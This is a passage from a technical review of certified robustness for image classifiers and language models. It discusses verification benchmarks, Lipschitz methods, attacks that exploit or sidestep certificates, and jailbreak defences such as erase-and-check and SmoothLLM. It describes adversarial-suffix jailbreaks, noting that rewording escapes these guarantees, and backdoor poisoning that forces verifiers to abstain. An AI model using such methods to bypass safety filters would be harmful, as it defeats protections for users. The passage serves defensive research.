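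| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CORA (small images) | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each. When researchers first verified them, some properties took days and a few never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 cases under a 116-second limit. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 64.5% of the cases under a 100-second limit. That figure understates its performance on an average image, because the benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN can certify. The 85% it settled in the CORA benchmark could overstate its ability to prove robustness, since most of those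 answers are counterexamples and it proved robustness in only 22 of the 180 cases.

The competition does include much larger networks, such as VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. The VGG-16 benchmark has only 18 cases, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each, and some let the attacker change just one pixel. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because ordinary ones are too hard to verify.

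Verification also limits what certified training can achieve. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen contributed six networks trained to make their robustness easier to prove, each with 10,000 test pictures. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 checks undecided after spending 1,000 seconds on each, more than 800 hours in all. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard seven-layer network had 83.5% clean and 66.0% certified accuracy, slightly better than the results in the previous section. A wider version had 85.4% clean but only 60.3% certified accuracy. The verifier left 14.3% of the wider network's pictures undecided and 6.6% of the narrower one's. If all of those pictures are robust, the wider network has the higher robust accuracy, 74.6% against 72.6%, but nobody can currently tell whether they are.

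Software that implements a sound method can still be faulty. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2025, a verifier called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 pictures, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so they disagreed on at least 19. On larger networks, NNV can use a method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. The organisers' strict scoring did not penalise NNV, but when they allowed a rounding error of one millionth in checking counterexamples, NNV had 19 incorrect results. Some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another because of rounding. The developers of vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it finished ahead of verifiers that research groups had developed for years. Ladner and colleagues include two benchmarks designed to expose unsound verifiers, one built from 3-SAT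 puzzles and one with hidden counterexamples.

### One number for the whole network

A Lipschitz certificate needs no search. Let K be a bound on how fast the difference between any two logits can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. If the top class leads by a margin Δ, no rival can catch up within a distance of

R = Δ / K.

For the two-pixel classifier, K is 5 and R is 2.5/5 = 0.5, as before. K is the same for every picture, so developers compute it once after training. Certifying a picture then takes one ordinary run and one division. Cullen and colleagues say that such methods can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing. Cohen's procedure uses 100,000 runs per picture, so the speedup over it should be far greater on a network of the same size.

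A small K is hard to find. For one linear layer, the exact constant is the most that its weight matrix can stretch any vector, and a ReLU never stretches anything. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound for the whole network, but the product grows quickly. If we take the product as the bound on logit differences, ten layers with a constant of 1.2 each give K = 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and a margin of 2 certifies a radius of about 0.32. With a constant of 3 per layer, K would be about 59,000 and the radius 0.00003.

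The product is often far larger than the true constant, because it is exact only when every layer stretches the same direction most. Suppose one layer doubles its first value and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. As with interval bounds, researchers responded by changing the networks to make the simple bound tight. Shrinking the weights is not enough, because halving the last layer's weights halves K but also halves every margin, which leaves the radius the same.

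#### Training with an extra class

GloRo networks, which Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson introduced in 2021, include the certificate in training. They add a logit for abstaining, equal to the highest rival logit plus εK. Suppose the top two ordinary logits are 3.0 and 2.0 and K is 6.2. At a radius of ε = 0.14, the extra logit is 2.87, so the network gives a certified answer. At ε = 0.25, the extra logit is 3.55, so the network abstains. The correct label is never "abstain", so ordinary training on all the logits pushes the network to keep its margins above εK.

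Cullen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee global. For any two inputs within ε of each other, the network either gives the same answer or abstains on at least one of them. The border between two classes becomes a band at least ε wide in which the network gives no answer. Accuracy depends on how many real pictures fall inside the band.

#### Layers that preserve length

Orthogonal layers prevent this compounding. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, as is the product over any number of such layers. The difference between two logits can still change by up to √2 per unit of input change, because one can rise while the other falls. A margin of 2 therefore certifies a radius of 1.41, compared with 0.32 in the ten-layer example.

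Gradient descent would normally destroy orthogonality at the first step. Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter avoided this in 2021 with the Cayley transform, a formula that turns freely adjustable weights into an orthogonal matrix. The formula requires a matrix inverse, which slows training. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, which erases some of the differences between classes, so many of these networks instead use a function that sorts pairs of values and keeps them all.

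LiResNet, which Kai Hu and colleagues published in 2023, adapts the approach to residual networks, a standard design for deep image classifiers. A residual block adds its input x to a processed version g(x). If g has a constant of 1, the usual bound for the block is 1 + 1 = 2, so the bound for ten blocks is 2^10 = 1,024. LiResNet makes g linear and applies the nonlinear function only after the addition. The block then computes x + Wx = (I + W)x, and the constant of the single matrix I + W is easy to compute. If W halves every value and reverses its sign, the usual bound is 1.5, but the true constant is 0.5.

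#### Accuracy at the usual radius

Researchers usually report certified accuracy for these networks at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. On CIFAR-10, the first GloRo networks reached about 58% certified accuracy and 77% clean accuracy. In 2024, Hu and colleagues reported about 78% certified and 87% clean accuracy after adding orthogonal layers to LiResNet and training on extra generated images. On ImageNet, the 2023 LiResNet reached about 35% certified and 46% clean accuracy.

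This radius is very small. It covers a change of 36 brightness steps to a single input value, or about two-thirds of a step to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture and less than a tenth of a step to every value of an ImageNet picture. The smoothed networks of Lei and colleagues certify 64% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, which is more than three times as large, though they need bigger models and thousands of runs per picture. This fits Cullen and colleagues' view that Lipschitz methods often give smaller certificates than smoothing and support fewer architectures.

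### Why attention doesn't fit

The transformer is the most important architecture that these methods can't handle in its usual form. Its central operation, attention, replaces each element of the input (such as a word or a patch of a picture) with a weighted average of all the elements. The weights depend on products of the elements' values. Hyunjik Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

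An example with three single-number elements, 0, t and −t, shows why, using attention without learned weights. The first element weights the others equally, so its output is 0. Increasing it slightly shifts weight from −t to t. When t is larger, the weights shift faster and the averaged values are further apart. The output changes at a rate of (1 + 2t²)/3 per unit change in the first element, which is 67 when t is 10 and 6,667 when t is 100, so no single K bounds this rate for every t.

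Pixel values are bounded, so a finite constant exists for real pictures, but it can be too large to certify anything useful. Kim and colleagues proposed a variant of attention that computes its weights from distances instead of dot products, and proved that it has a finite constant. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can handle standard attention because they bound the network only near one input, but the successes so far are on very small transformers.

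### Is the loss of accuracy inevitable?

Every method so far loses accuracy to make robustness provable, and some researchers have suspected that this trade-off is fundamental. Mangal and colleagues argue that in theory it is not, building on a 2020 result by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Leino. They again assume that inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart.

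The argument uses a classifier whose logit for each class is minus the distance from x to the nearest possible picture of that class. A picture of a cat then has a cat logit of 0, and every other logit is −2ε or lower, so the margin is at least 2ε. Moving x by one unit changes any distance by at most one unit, so the difference between two logits changes by at most 2. With K = 2, the certified radius is at least 2ε/2 = ε. The classifier therefore labels every picture correctly and is robust at radius ε.

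Earlier papers constructed data on which accuracy and robustness conflict, but those data lack the required separation, because an allowed change can turn a typical input of one class into a typical input of another. Standard image datasets seem to have this separation. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images with different labels differ by at least about 0.2 in ℓ∞ distance, more than three times the separation needed for a radius of 8/255. The best network in the previous section certified about 40% of images at that radius, so, given the theorem, the remaining losses seem to come from the methods rather than the task.

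But the construction uses the distance to every possible picture of a class, including those nobody has taken. With only the training pictures, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new picture the label of the training picture closest to it in pixel distance. That closest picture often shows something else, so the classifier gets well under half of CIFAR-10 right. Separation guarantees that a boundary with enough room on both sides exists, but knowing this isn't enough to find where the boundary runs between the training examples.

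A network would also have to represent this function with a tight bound on K. Leino argues that networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, are poorly suited to this because they need more capacity to certify a robust boundary efficiently than to represent it. Larger networks may then fit the training pictures without certifying many new ones. He suggests using smoother activation functions. Mangal and colleagues consider training with Lipschitz bounds perhaps the most promising route to accurate networks that are easy to certify, but their theorem gives no estimate of how much data or capacity that would take.

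## What a certificate leaves uncovered

Every certificate described so far covers changes up to a given size, in one norm, around one input. Many practical attacks make much larger changes, or change the picture in ways the norm measures badly. Even within its stated limits, a certificate can mislead the people who rely on it. Researchers have also attacked certified systems without disproving the theorems behind them.

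### Stickers and shifted edges

Suppose a sticker on an object covers a square of 50 by 50 pixels in a photograph, about 5% of a 224 by 224 picture. If the sticker shifts each of the square's 7,500 colour values by 0.3, the ℓ2 size of the change is 0.3 × √7,500, or about 26. The radii that randomized smoothing certifies are much smaller. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) reports average radii of 0.30, 0.61 and 1.04 for unmodified ImageNet pictures, at noise levels of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00.

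With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, shifting all three colours of a single pixel by 0.3 is a change of ℓ2 length 0.52, which a certificate with a radius of 0.5 doesn't cover. The same shift across a 50-by-50-pixel patch requires a radius of about 26. To certify that radius from 100,000 votes, randomized smoothing would need noise with a σ of at least 6.8, nearly seven times the distance from black to white. Certificates in the ℓ∞ norm don't solve this either, because 0.3 is about 77 brightness steps and certified training already performs poorly at 8.

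Such attacks have worked with physical objects. Mangal and colleagues list eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool facial recognition systems, and patches that make a vehicle's classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They concede that the usual threat model is too weak for attackers like these, because it caps the size of the change. It also assumes the attacker can change every pixel, which is more control than a person with a sticker has.

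Small camera movements fall just as far outside the certified ball. Suppose a picture is dark (0.2) to the left of a vertical edge and bright (0.8) to the right. Moving the edge sideways by one pixel, which no viewer would notice, changes a column of 224 pixels by 0.6 in each colour, for an ℓ2 distance of 15.6. Rotating a picture by a degree or two moves many edges at once.

### Certificates for stickers and rotations

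Researchers can also write certificates for these changes directly. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published one for stickers, with a proof based on counting votes. The classifier looks at one narrow vertical band of the picture at a time and votes on each. If the picture is 224 pixels wide and a 25-pixel band starts at every column, wrapping round at the right-hand side, there are 224 votes. A sticker 50 pixels wide touches 50 + 25 − 1 = 74 bands, wherever it is, and the attacker can change only those votes. Moving 74 votes from the leading class to the runner-up cuts the lead by 148, so the sticker can't change the result if the lead is above 148.

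This proof holds whatever the attacker prints on the sticker. But each vote uses only about a ninth of the picture, and the leading class needs at least 187 of the 224 votes if all the others go to one rival. A picture whose object fills half the bands will rarely get that many. Two stickers of the same size could together touch up to 148 bands, so the lead would have to exceed 296, which is impossible with 224 votes. Narrower bands would reduce the number of votes that a sticker can reach, but each vote would then use even less of the picture.

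For rotations, Mangal and colleagues point to work that bounds the parameters of the change instead of the pixels. A rotation has one parameter, the angle. A smoothed classifier could vote over copies of the image rotated by angles drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If 99% of the votes agree, Cohen's formula gives a radius of 10 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or about 23 degrees. Because there is only one dimension, this avoids the √d penalty that makes ℓ∞ guarantees so weak on large pictures.

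The formula assumes that rotating a picture by 5 degrees and then by 3 gives the same result as rotating it once by 8. On a grid of pixels the results differ slightly, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels and may push corners out of the frame. A sound certificate must also bound this error, and allowing for it shrinks the certified range.

Each of these certificates covers one family of changes. The band vote covers stickers but not rotations, and the reverse is true of the rotation vote. An attacker can choose a change that no certificate covers, or combine several changes. Cullen and colleagues suggest layering certificates to widen the coverage, but each layer adds computation.

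Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can certify the property people want, which is that the label stays the same whenever the picture looks the same to a person. No one has a formal definition of "looks the same". A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once. Mangal and colleagues still defend the norms as a minimum requirement, much as Carlini and colleagues do. They cite experiments in which improving norm-bounded robustness also improved robustness to other changes, though no proof guarantees that improvement.

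### Can an attacked input carry a certificate?

Cullen and colleagues write that "adversarial examples can also be certified". This seems to contradict Mangal and colleagues' proof that if a system certifies every input before answering, no input it answers is an adversarial example.

A certificate can be valid even when the label it certifies is wrong. For example, suppose a classifier labels positive numbers A and negative numbers B, so the boundary is at 0. The clean input is 0.3, and its correct label is A. An attacker moves it to −0.5, which the classifier wrongly labels B. The attacked input still has a valid certificate for every change smaller than 0.5, because no such change reaches the boundary.

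Mangal and colleagues' proof assumes that the attacker's budget is no larger than the radius the system certifies. If the system certifies a radius of 0.4 at −0.5, every input between −0.9 and −0.1 gets the label B. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 must have started in that interval, so the original input was also labeled B. The attacker in the example moved the input by 0.8, twice what the proof allows. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction holds against an attacker who stays within the certified radius, but they argue that the received input doesn't show how far it was moved, so the verifier can't check whether the attacker kept to the assumed budget.

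In this example, a system that requires a radius of 0.4 would do worse than one that never checks the radius. It would abstain on the clean input, which is only 0.3 from the boundary, and return the wrong answer for the attacked input.

The check still forces an attacker to move the input farther. Changing the label takes a move of just over 0.3, but an attacker who also needs a certificate of radius 0.4 has to move the input by at least 0.7. This holds in any number of dimensions, because the clean input sits in a ball where every label is A, the attacked input sits in a ball where every label is B, and the two balls cannot overlap. The distance between the inputs is therefore at least the sum of the radii.

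A certificate does not show that the label is correct, even when the attacker stays within budget. If the classifier already mislabels the clean image, the certificate proves only that the attacker didn't cause the mistake.

Cullen and colleagues also consider whether a small certified radius could at least serve as a warning sign, since attacked inputs tend to lie near a decision boundary. They call this a heuristic without theoretical support, and conclude that certification currently provides reliable information only when an input cannot be certified.

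### Large changes that look small

Ghiasi and colleagues had, in effect, tested that heuristic in 2020 by building attacked pictures with large certificates. Their Shadow Attack drops the limit on the size of the change and instead penalises conspicuous changes. One penalty keeps the change smooth by discouraging differences between neighbouring pixels. Another limits the average shift in each colour. A third keeps the red, green and blue changes similar, so that parts of the picture become lighter or darker without changing hue. The resulting change looks like a soft shadow, and its norm can be far larger than the certified radius.

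To change a smoothed classifier's vote, Ghiasi and colleagues drew 400 noisy copies of the picture and adjusted the shadow until the copies received the same wrong label. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook. On pictures where the classifier didn't abstain, the attack always succeeded, and a version restricted to grey shadows succeeded 98.5% of the time.

The table gives the mean certified radius for natural and attacked pictures.

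| Dataset | σ | Natural | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, attacked pictures have larger certified radii than natural ones at every noise level, so a system that raised its required radius would tend to reject natural pictures first. The ImageNet results are mixed. At the two higher noise levels, the attacked pictures' average radius is about three-fifths that of natural pictures, which contradicts the paper's statement that its attacks produce larger radii on average. But Ghiasi and colleagues saved computation by trying only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each ImageNet picture, and a fuller search might have found larger radii.

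They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which come with deterministic ℓ∞ certificates. At a radius of 8/255, the larger networks certified correct labels for an average of about 29% of natural images and wrong labels for about 33% of attacked ones. At 2/255, the paper gives inconsistent figures for the attack's success rate, roughly 15% in the text but 46% to 50% as implied by the table.

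Each certificate is still true, because no small change to the attacked picture alters its label. The evidence is weaker for the claim that people wouldn't notice the shadows, since Ghiasi and colleagues offer sample pictures but no tests with viewers. They propose no fix, and there may not be one that still measures changes by the norm. A certificate with a radius large enough to cover the shadows would also have to cover every other change of the same length, including some that turn one object into another.

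### Certificates as a guide for attackers

An attacker need not search the region that a certificate covers. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this fact to build an attack in *Et Tu Certifications*. The attack starts at the clean image and moves in the direction that most reduces the top class's lead. Each step is slightly longer than the certified radius, since a shorter one could not change the label. The attack repeats this until the label changes, avoiding every region that earlier certificates have ruled out.

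It then uses the certificates to shrink the change. On the number line, the attacked input at −0.5 has a certificate of 0.5, so the attacker can move it 0.45 back towards the original, to −0.05, and know in advance that the label will still be wrong. This reduces the total change from 0.8 to 0.35.

Cullen and colleagues compared their method with four standard attacks on smoothed classifiers. They report that it found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and that its median change was more than 10% smaller. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it succeeded on 91% of images with a median change of 0.83, taking half a second per image. PGD succeeded on 92% with a median of 0.92, taking about two seconds.

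The gap between the attacks looks larger on ImageNet but is harder to interpret, because each median covers only the pictures that the attack broke. At the same σ, the medians were 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for PGD, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of pictures and PGD on 82%. An attack that fails on the hardest pictures will have a lower median for that reason alone.

The attack doesn't break any certificate, because every change it finds is longer than the certified radius. It also helps defenders by limiting how large the true safe distance could be. On CIFAR-10, the changes were typically about 56% longer than the certified radius, so the true safe distance for a typical picture is at most about one and a half times what smoothing can prove. The corresponding figures for ImageNet were 127% and 157%, which leaves more room for better certificates or better attacks.

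As a defense, Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates secret. Withholding only the radius isn't enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can recompute it, and their attack still beat the others when it had only an estimate of σ. They suggest releasing only the predicted class, but they didn't test how well that works. Secrecy can help only against attackers who don't know the whole model, because those who do can run the verifier themselves.

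### Rounding errors

The theorems behind certificates are about real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. If rounding errors make a verifier's computed radius slightly too large, an adversarial example can exist within it. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched systematically for such cases. For a linear classifier, they moved the input straight towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then tried thousands of nearby points that differed only in the last digits. In one case, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925 and a change of length 333.6087764918924 flipped the label.

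In a test on neural networks, each picture was moved towards the boundary in tiny steps until its label changed, and a verifier was then used to check a radius equal to the distance travelled. A sound verifier should never certify that radius, because it reaches a picture with a different label. β-CROWN, a predecessor of the verifier that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 MNIST pictures (2.6%) on a toy network with one hidden neuron. A verifier based on mixed integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 pictures (15.8%) on an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden neurons.

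These rates may overstate the problem, because the computed length of the attacker's change is rounded too. On linear classifiers, Jin and colleagues also ran a stricter test that counted a success only if the true length of the change was within the computed radius. The highest rate for classifiers trained on MNIST fell from 23% to 0.16%. They didn't apply the stricter test to neural networks.

Jin and colleagues report success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing, but most of those successes probably don't come from rounding error. At σ = 3, the rate fell from 8.8% to 0.4% when the number of noisy copies rose from 100 to 10,000. Extra copies reduce sampling error but not rounding error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two kinds of error.

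An error in the thirteenth decimal place of a computed radius barely helps an attacker, since moving the picture very slightly further would have worked anyway. But certificates are attractive because they have no exceptions, and the errors aren't always tiny. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier, with input values in the billions and weights of a few billionths, whose computed radius was off by as much as 1,000. Subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is therefore not sound in general.

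They fix this by replacing each number in the calculation with two, one rounded down and one rounded up, so that the true value always lies between them. The system then reports the lower end of the final range as the radius. They prove that this is sound for any formula built from operations that have such rounded versions. On random linear classifiers, it cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero. They left neural network verifiers to later work, and rounding was still causing disputes over counterexamples at the 2025 verification competition.

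### Forcing the system to abstain

An attacker who cannot force a wrong label can still make the system abstain, using a perturbation no larger than the certificate covers. Suppose the system on the number line requires a radius of 0.4 and the clean input is at 0.7. The system certifies the input and answers. If an attacker moves the input by 0.4, to 0.3, it is too close to the boundary and the system abstains. To guarantee an answer under attack, the clean input must be at least twice the required radius from the boundary, or 0.8, because the attack can remove 0.4 of that distance and the check requires the other 0.4.

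Certified accuracy at the required radius therefore overstates how often such a system would answer correctly under attack. Cohen's σ = 0.50 model certifies 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0. Ignoring sampling error, a system that used this model and required a radius of 0.5 would be guaranteed to answer correctly on only those 37% against an attacker with a budget of 0.5.

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes a way to cause abstention on a large scale. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels or a sticker. Earlier backdoors made the model return a wrong label, but this one makes the verifier fail even if the label is right. The evaluators' test pictures don't contain the trigger, so the model passes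 with good certified accuracy.

A supplier who trains the model can build the backdoor in directly. An attacker with no access to the training process can add poisoned examples to the data, which is feasible when developers collect pictures from the web or from users. Lorenz and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data and lowered the share of predictions that the verifier could certify by up to 95 percentage points.

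The damage then depends on what the system does when it abstains. Suppose it handles 10,000 pictures an hour, certifies 97% of them and sends the other 300 to human reviewers. If an attacker put the trigger on every picture and the certified share fell by 95 points to 2%, the reviewers would receive 9,800. They could fall behind, or the operator could start accepting uncertified answers, which removes the protection. A spam filter can hold messages until the reviewers catch up, but a car detecting obstacles has no time to wait for them.

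Lorenz and colleagues adapted several existing backdoor defences to this attack, but the defences had little or no effect. The attack's main limitation is that it requires influence over the model before deployment, which a norm-bounded threat model doesn't consider. A company that buys a finished model gives its supplier that influence.

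## Certificates for language models

An attacker can change a pixel value by a small amount, and a norm can measure the change. A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can't change one by a small numerical amount. Researchers have therefore proved guarantees against attackers who add, delete or replace a limited number of tokens. Most of these guarantees cover only a few tokens or only added text, so an attacker can usually escape them by rewording a sentence.

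### Counting edits

A norm compares two inputs position by position, so the inputs must have the same length. If someone inserts a word at the start of a sentence, every later word shifts by one position and almost every position differs. Edit distance avoids this problem by counting the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another, so the extra word counts as 1. Some certificates use the simpler ℓ0 or Hamming distance, which counts only substitutions.

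Neither count measures how much the meaning changes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) points out that one substitution turns "He likes cat" into "He hates cat", so even a radius of 1 can force a classifier to mislabel a sentence. A paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning.

Huang and colleagues tested their own method on malicious software, where the input is a file and the edits are to its bytes. Their version of randomized smoothing deletes each byte with probability p, runs the classifier on what remains, and takes a vote over many such copies. Suppose an attacker substitutes r bytes. With probability pʳ, a copy has lost all of them and looks just as it would have without the attack. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − pʳ of the vote. With two classes, the label is safe if

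μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2,

where μ is the leading class's share of the vote. Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound covers insertions and deletions.

At p = 0.995, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 138 bytes. On one set of Windows files, the median certified radius was 137 bytes, and accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 96.5%. With about 1,000 runs of the classifier per file, certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. Raising p to 0.999 increased the median radius to 688 bytes but cut accuracy to 83.7%. On a second set of files, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points even though the median radius was only 68 bytes.

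A change of 128 bytes can matter, because when Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of detection rules on a sample of files, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each. But four of the six published attacks they tried change files by well over the certified distance.

The method suits files because they are long. At a deletion rate of p = 0.995, a 250,000-byte file keeps about 1,250 bytes, but a 16-token request would usually lose all its tokens. *AdaptDel* (2025) applies deletion smoothing to text with an adaptive deletion rate.

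### Erase-and-check

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. Some jailbreaks add a string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a defence called erase-and-check. It relies on a safety filter, a classifier that labels a text as harmful or safe. If the attacker can add tokens only at the end, the procedure is:

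1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these texts.

If the attacker adds six tokens to a harmful request and d is 10, the procedure checks the version with those six tokens erased, which is the original request. If the filter catches that request on its own, the procedure must flag the attacked prompt, whatever the six tokens were. If the attacker adds 11 tokens, every version still contains at least one of them and the guarantee no longer applies.

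The certified detection rate is therefore the share of harmful requests that the filter catches with no attack. Kumar and colleagues measured it on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. The rate was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that they trained for the task, caught all 120 requests kept for testing.

A majority vote over the same erased texts could certify at most d/2 added tokens. Erase-and-check certifies more because it labels a prompt harmful if it finds even one of those texts harmful. This rule works because a jailbreaker only wants harmful prompts to look safe, so the proof doesn't have to rule out safe prompts being labeled harmful.

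#### The number of checks

For a suffix of up to d tokens, the procedure needs d + 1 checks. If the attacker may insert one unbroken block anywhere, it has to try erasing every block. For blocks of up to three tokens in a resulting 100-token prompt, that takes 298 checks. If the three tokens may be scattered, it has to try every set of up to three positions:

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 checks.

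Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens through the prompt, but they tested this case with DistilBERT on harmless prompts averaging 14 tokens. The last two columns give their results, and the check counts follow from the formula.

| Scattered tokens covered | Checks, 14-token prompt | Checks, 100-token prompt | Seconds per prompt | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
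| 2 | 106 | 5,051 | 0.32 | 100% |
| 4 | 1,471 | 4.1 million | 4.59 | 100% |
| 6 | 6,476 | 1.27 billion | 28.11 | 99.2% |

For ordinary prompts of a few hundred tokens, the procedure is practical only against suffixes and short blocks.

#### False alarms

Each extra check raises the chance of flagging a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, the procedure would flag 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks, 26% with 298, and practically all of them with 166,751.

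Errors on nearly identical texts are not independent, and the measured error rates were much lower. With a suffix limit of 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98%. The Llama 2 version did noticeably worse with inserted blocks, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to 12 tokens. The DistilBERT version still passed 98.3% at 30 tokens, probably because they had trained it on erased versions of harmless prompts, labelled as safe.

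Those harmless prompts were easy to classify, however. ChatGPT wrote them about subjects such as solar energy and Halloween. A prompt like "how not to start a fire" is harder, because erasing "not" reverses its meaning. The false-alarm rate on real traffic could be much higher.

#### Changes to the request itself

The guarantee covers only added tokens. If the attacker rewords the request, the original no longer appears among the erased texts, and Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work. This gap is serious for jailbreaks because a person who wants a harmful answer writes the whole prompt, whereas an attacker in the usual image setting starts from an existing picture. They can try different phrasings until the filter misses one, and the Llama 2 filter missed 8% of the test requests even without an attack.

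### SmoothLLM's assumption

*SmoothLLM* (2023), by Robey, Wong and colleagues, describes a defence that makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes q per cent of the characters in each, and has the language model answer every copy. A judge program marks each answer as jailbroken or not, and the system returns one that agrees with the majority. The random changes easily disrupted the gibberish suffixes used to jailbreak models. With more than six copies, the success rate of one standard attack fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2.

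The paper also offers a guarantee, which assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails exactly when k or more characters of the suffix change. The values of k and q and the lengths of the prompt and suffix determine the probability that a single altered copy defeats the attack. If that probability is 80%, at least five of ten copies will defeat the attack 99.4% of the time.

This result is much weaker than the smoothing theorem for images, which holds for every change within the radius. It covers only attacks that are fragile in the assumed way, and the defender cannot check whether a new attack is. The average Llama 2 prompt in the paper has 168 characters, so q = 10 changes 16 of them. If an attack can survive 16 changed characters, the formula gives no protection. Taken literally, the assumption also fails whenever two very different suffixes of the same length work on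 the same request.

Attacks written in ordinary sentences can still work after many typos. When Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against one such attack, the defence cut the success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that the k-unstable assumption rarely holds in practice. It replaces the assumption with a probabilistic one, but still assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

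SmoothLLM also runs the model N times, once for each altered copy of the prompt, and makes answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed in each, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### Token certificates since 2025

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates that need no assumption about the attack. The method smooths a safety detector by randomly replacing or masking tokens in many copies of a prompt and measuring how often the detector flags a copy. It then looks for the worst detector that fits this measurement.

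This search follows the Gaussian proof but uses possible noisy texts instead of patches of space. Chen and colleagues treat it as a knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the best set of items that fits in a limited space. A detector either flags a text or doesn't, so no item can be split, and using this fact tightens the bound.

A detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 token substitutions on AdvBench. AdvBench requests average about 16 tokens by Kumar and colleagues' count, so the certificate covers about one token in eight. For Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 substitutions when the attacker could change only a padded region representing the attack suffix, but published attacks use suffixes of about 20 tokens. Neither radius covers realistic rewording, which can easily change half the words in a request.

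#### A certificate that hides tokens

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide tokens instead of replacing them. Their system leaves the developer's instructions intact but shows the model only k randomly chosen tokens of the user's text. It repeats this many times and takes a vote between refusing and complying. Because ordinary models handle such fragments badly, the method also fine-tunes the model on them. They report that on Llama-3 the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts. The attack success rates come from testing attacks, so they are not certified rates.

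The certificate itself seems to contain an error. Let c be the probability that a copy shows none of the tokens the attacker changed. The attack can affect every other copy, and each vote that switches sides cuts the lead by two, as in the sticker certificate. A sound certificate therefore requires

pA − pB > 2 − 2c.

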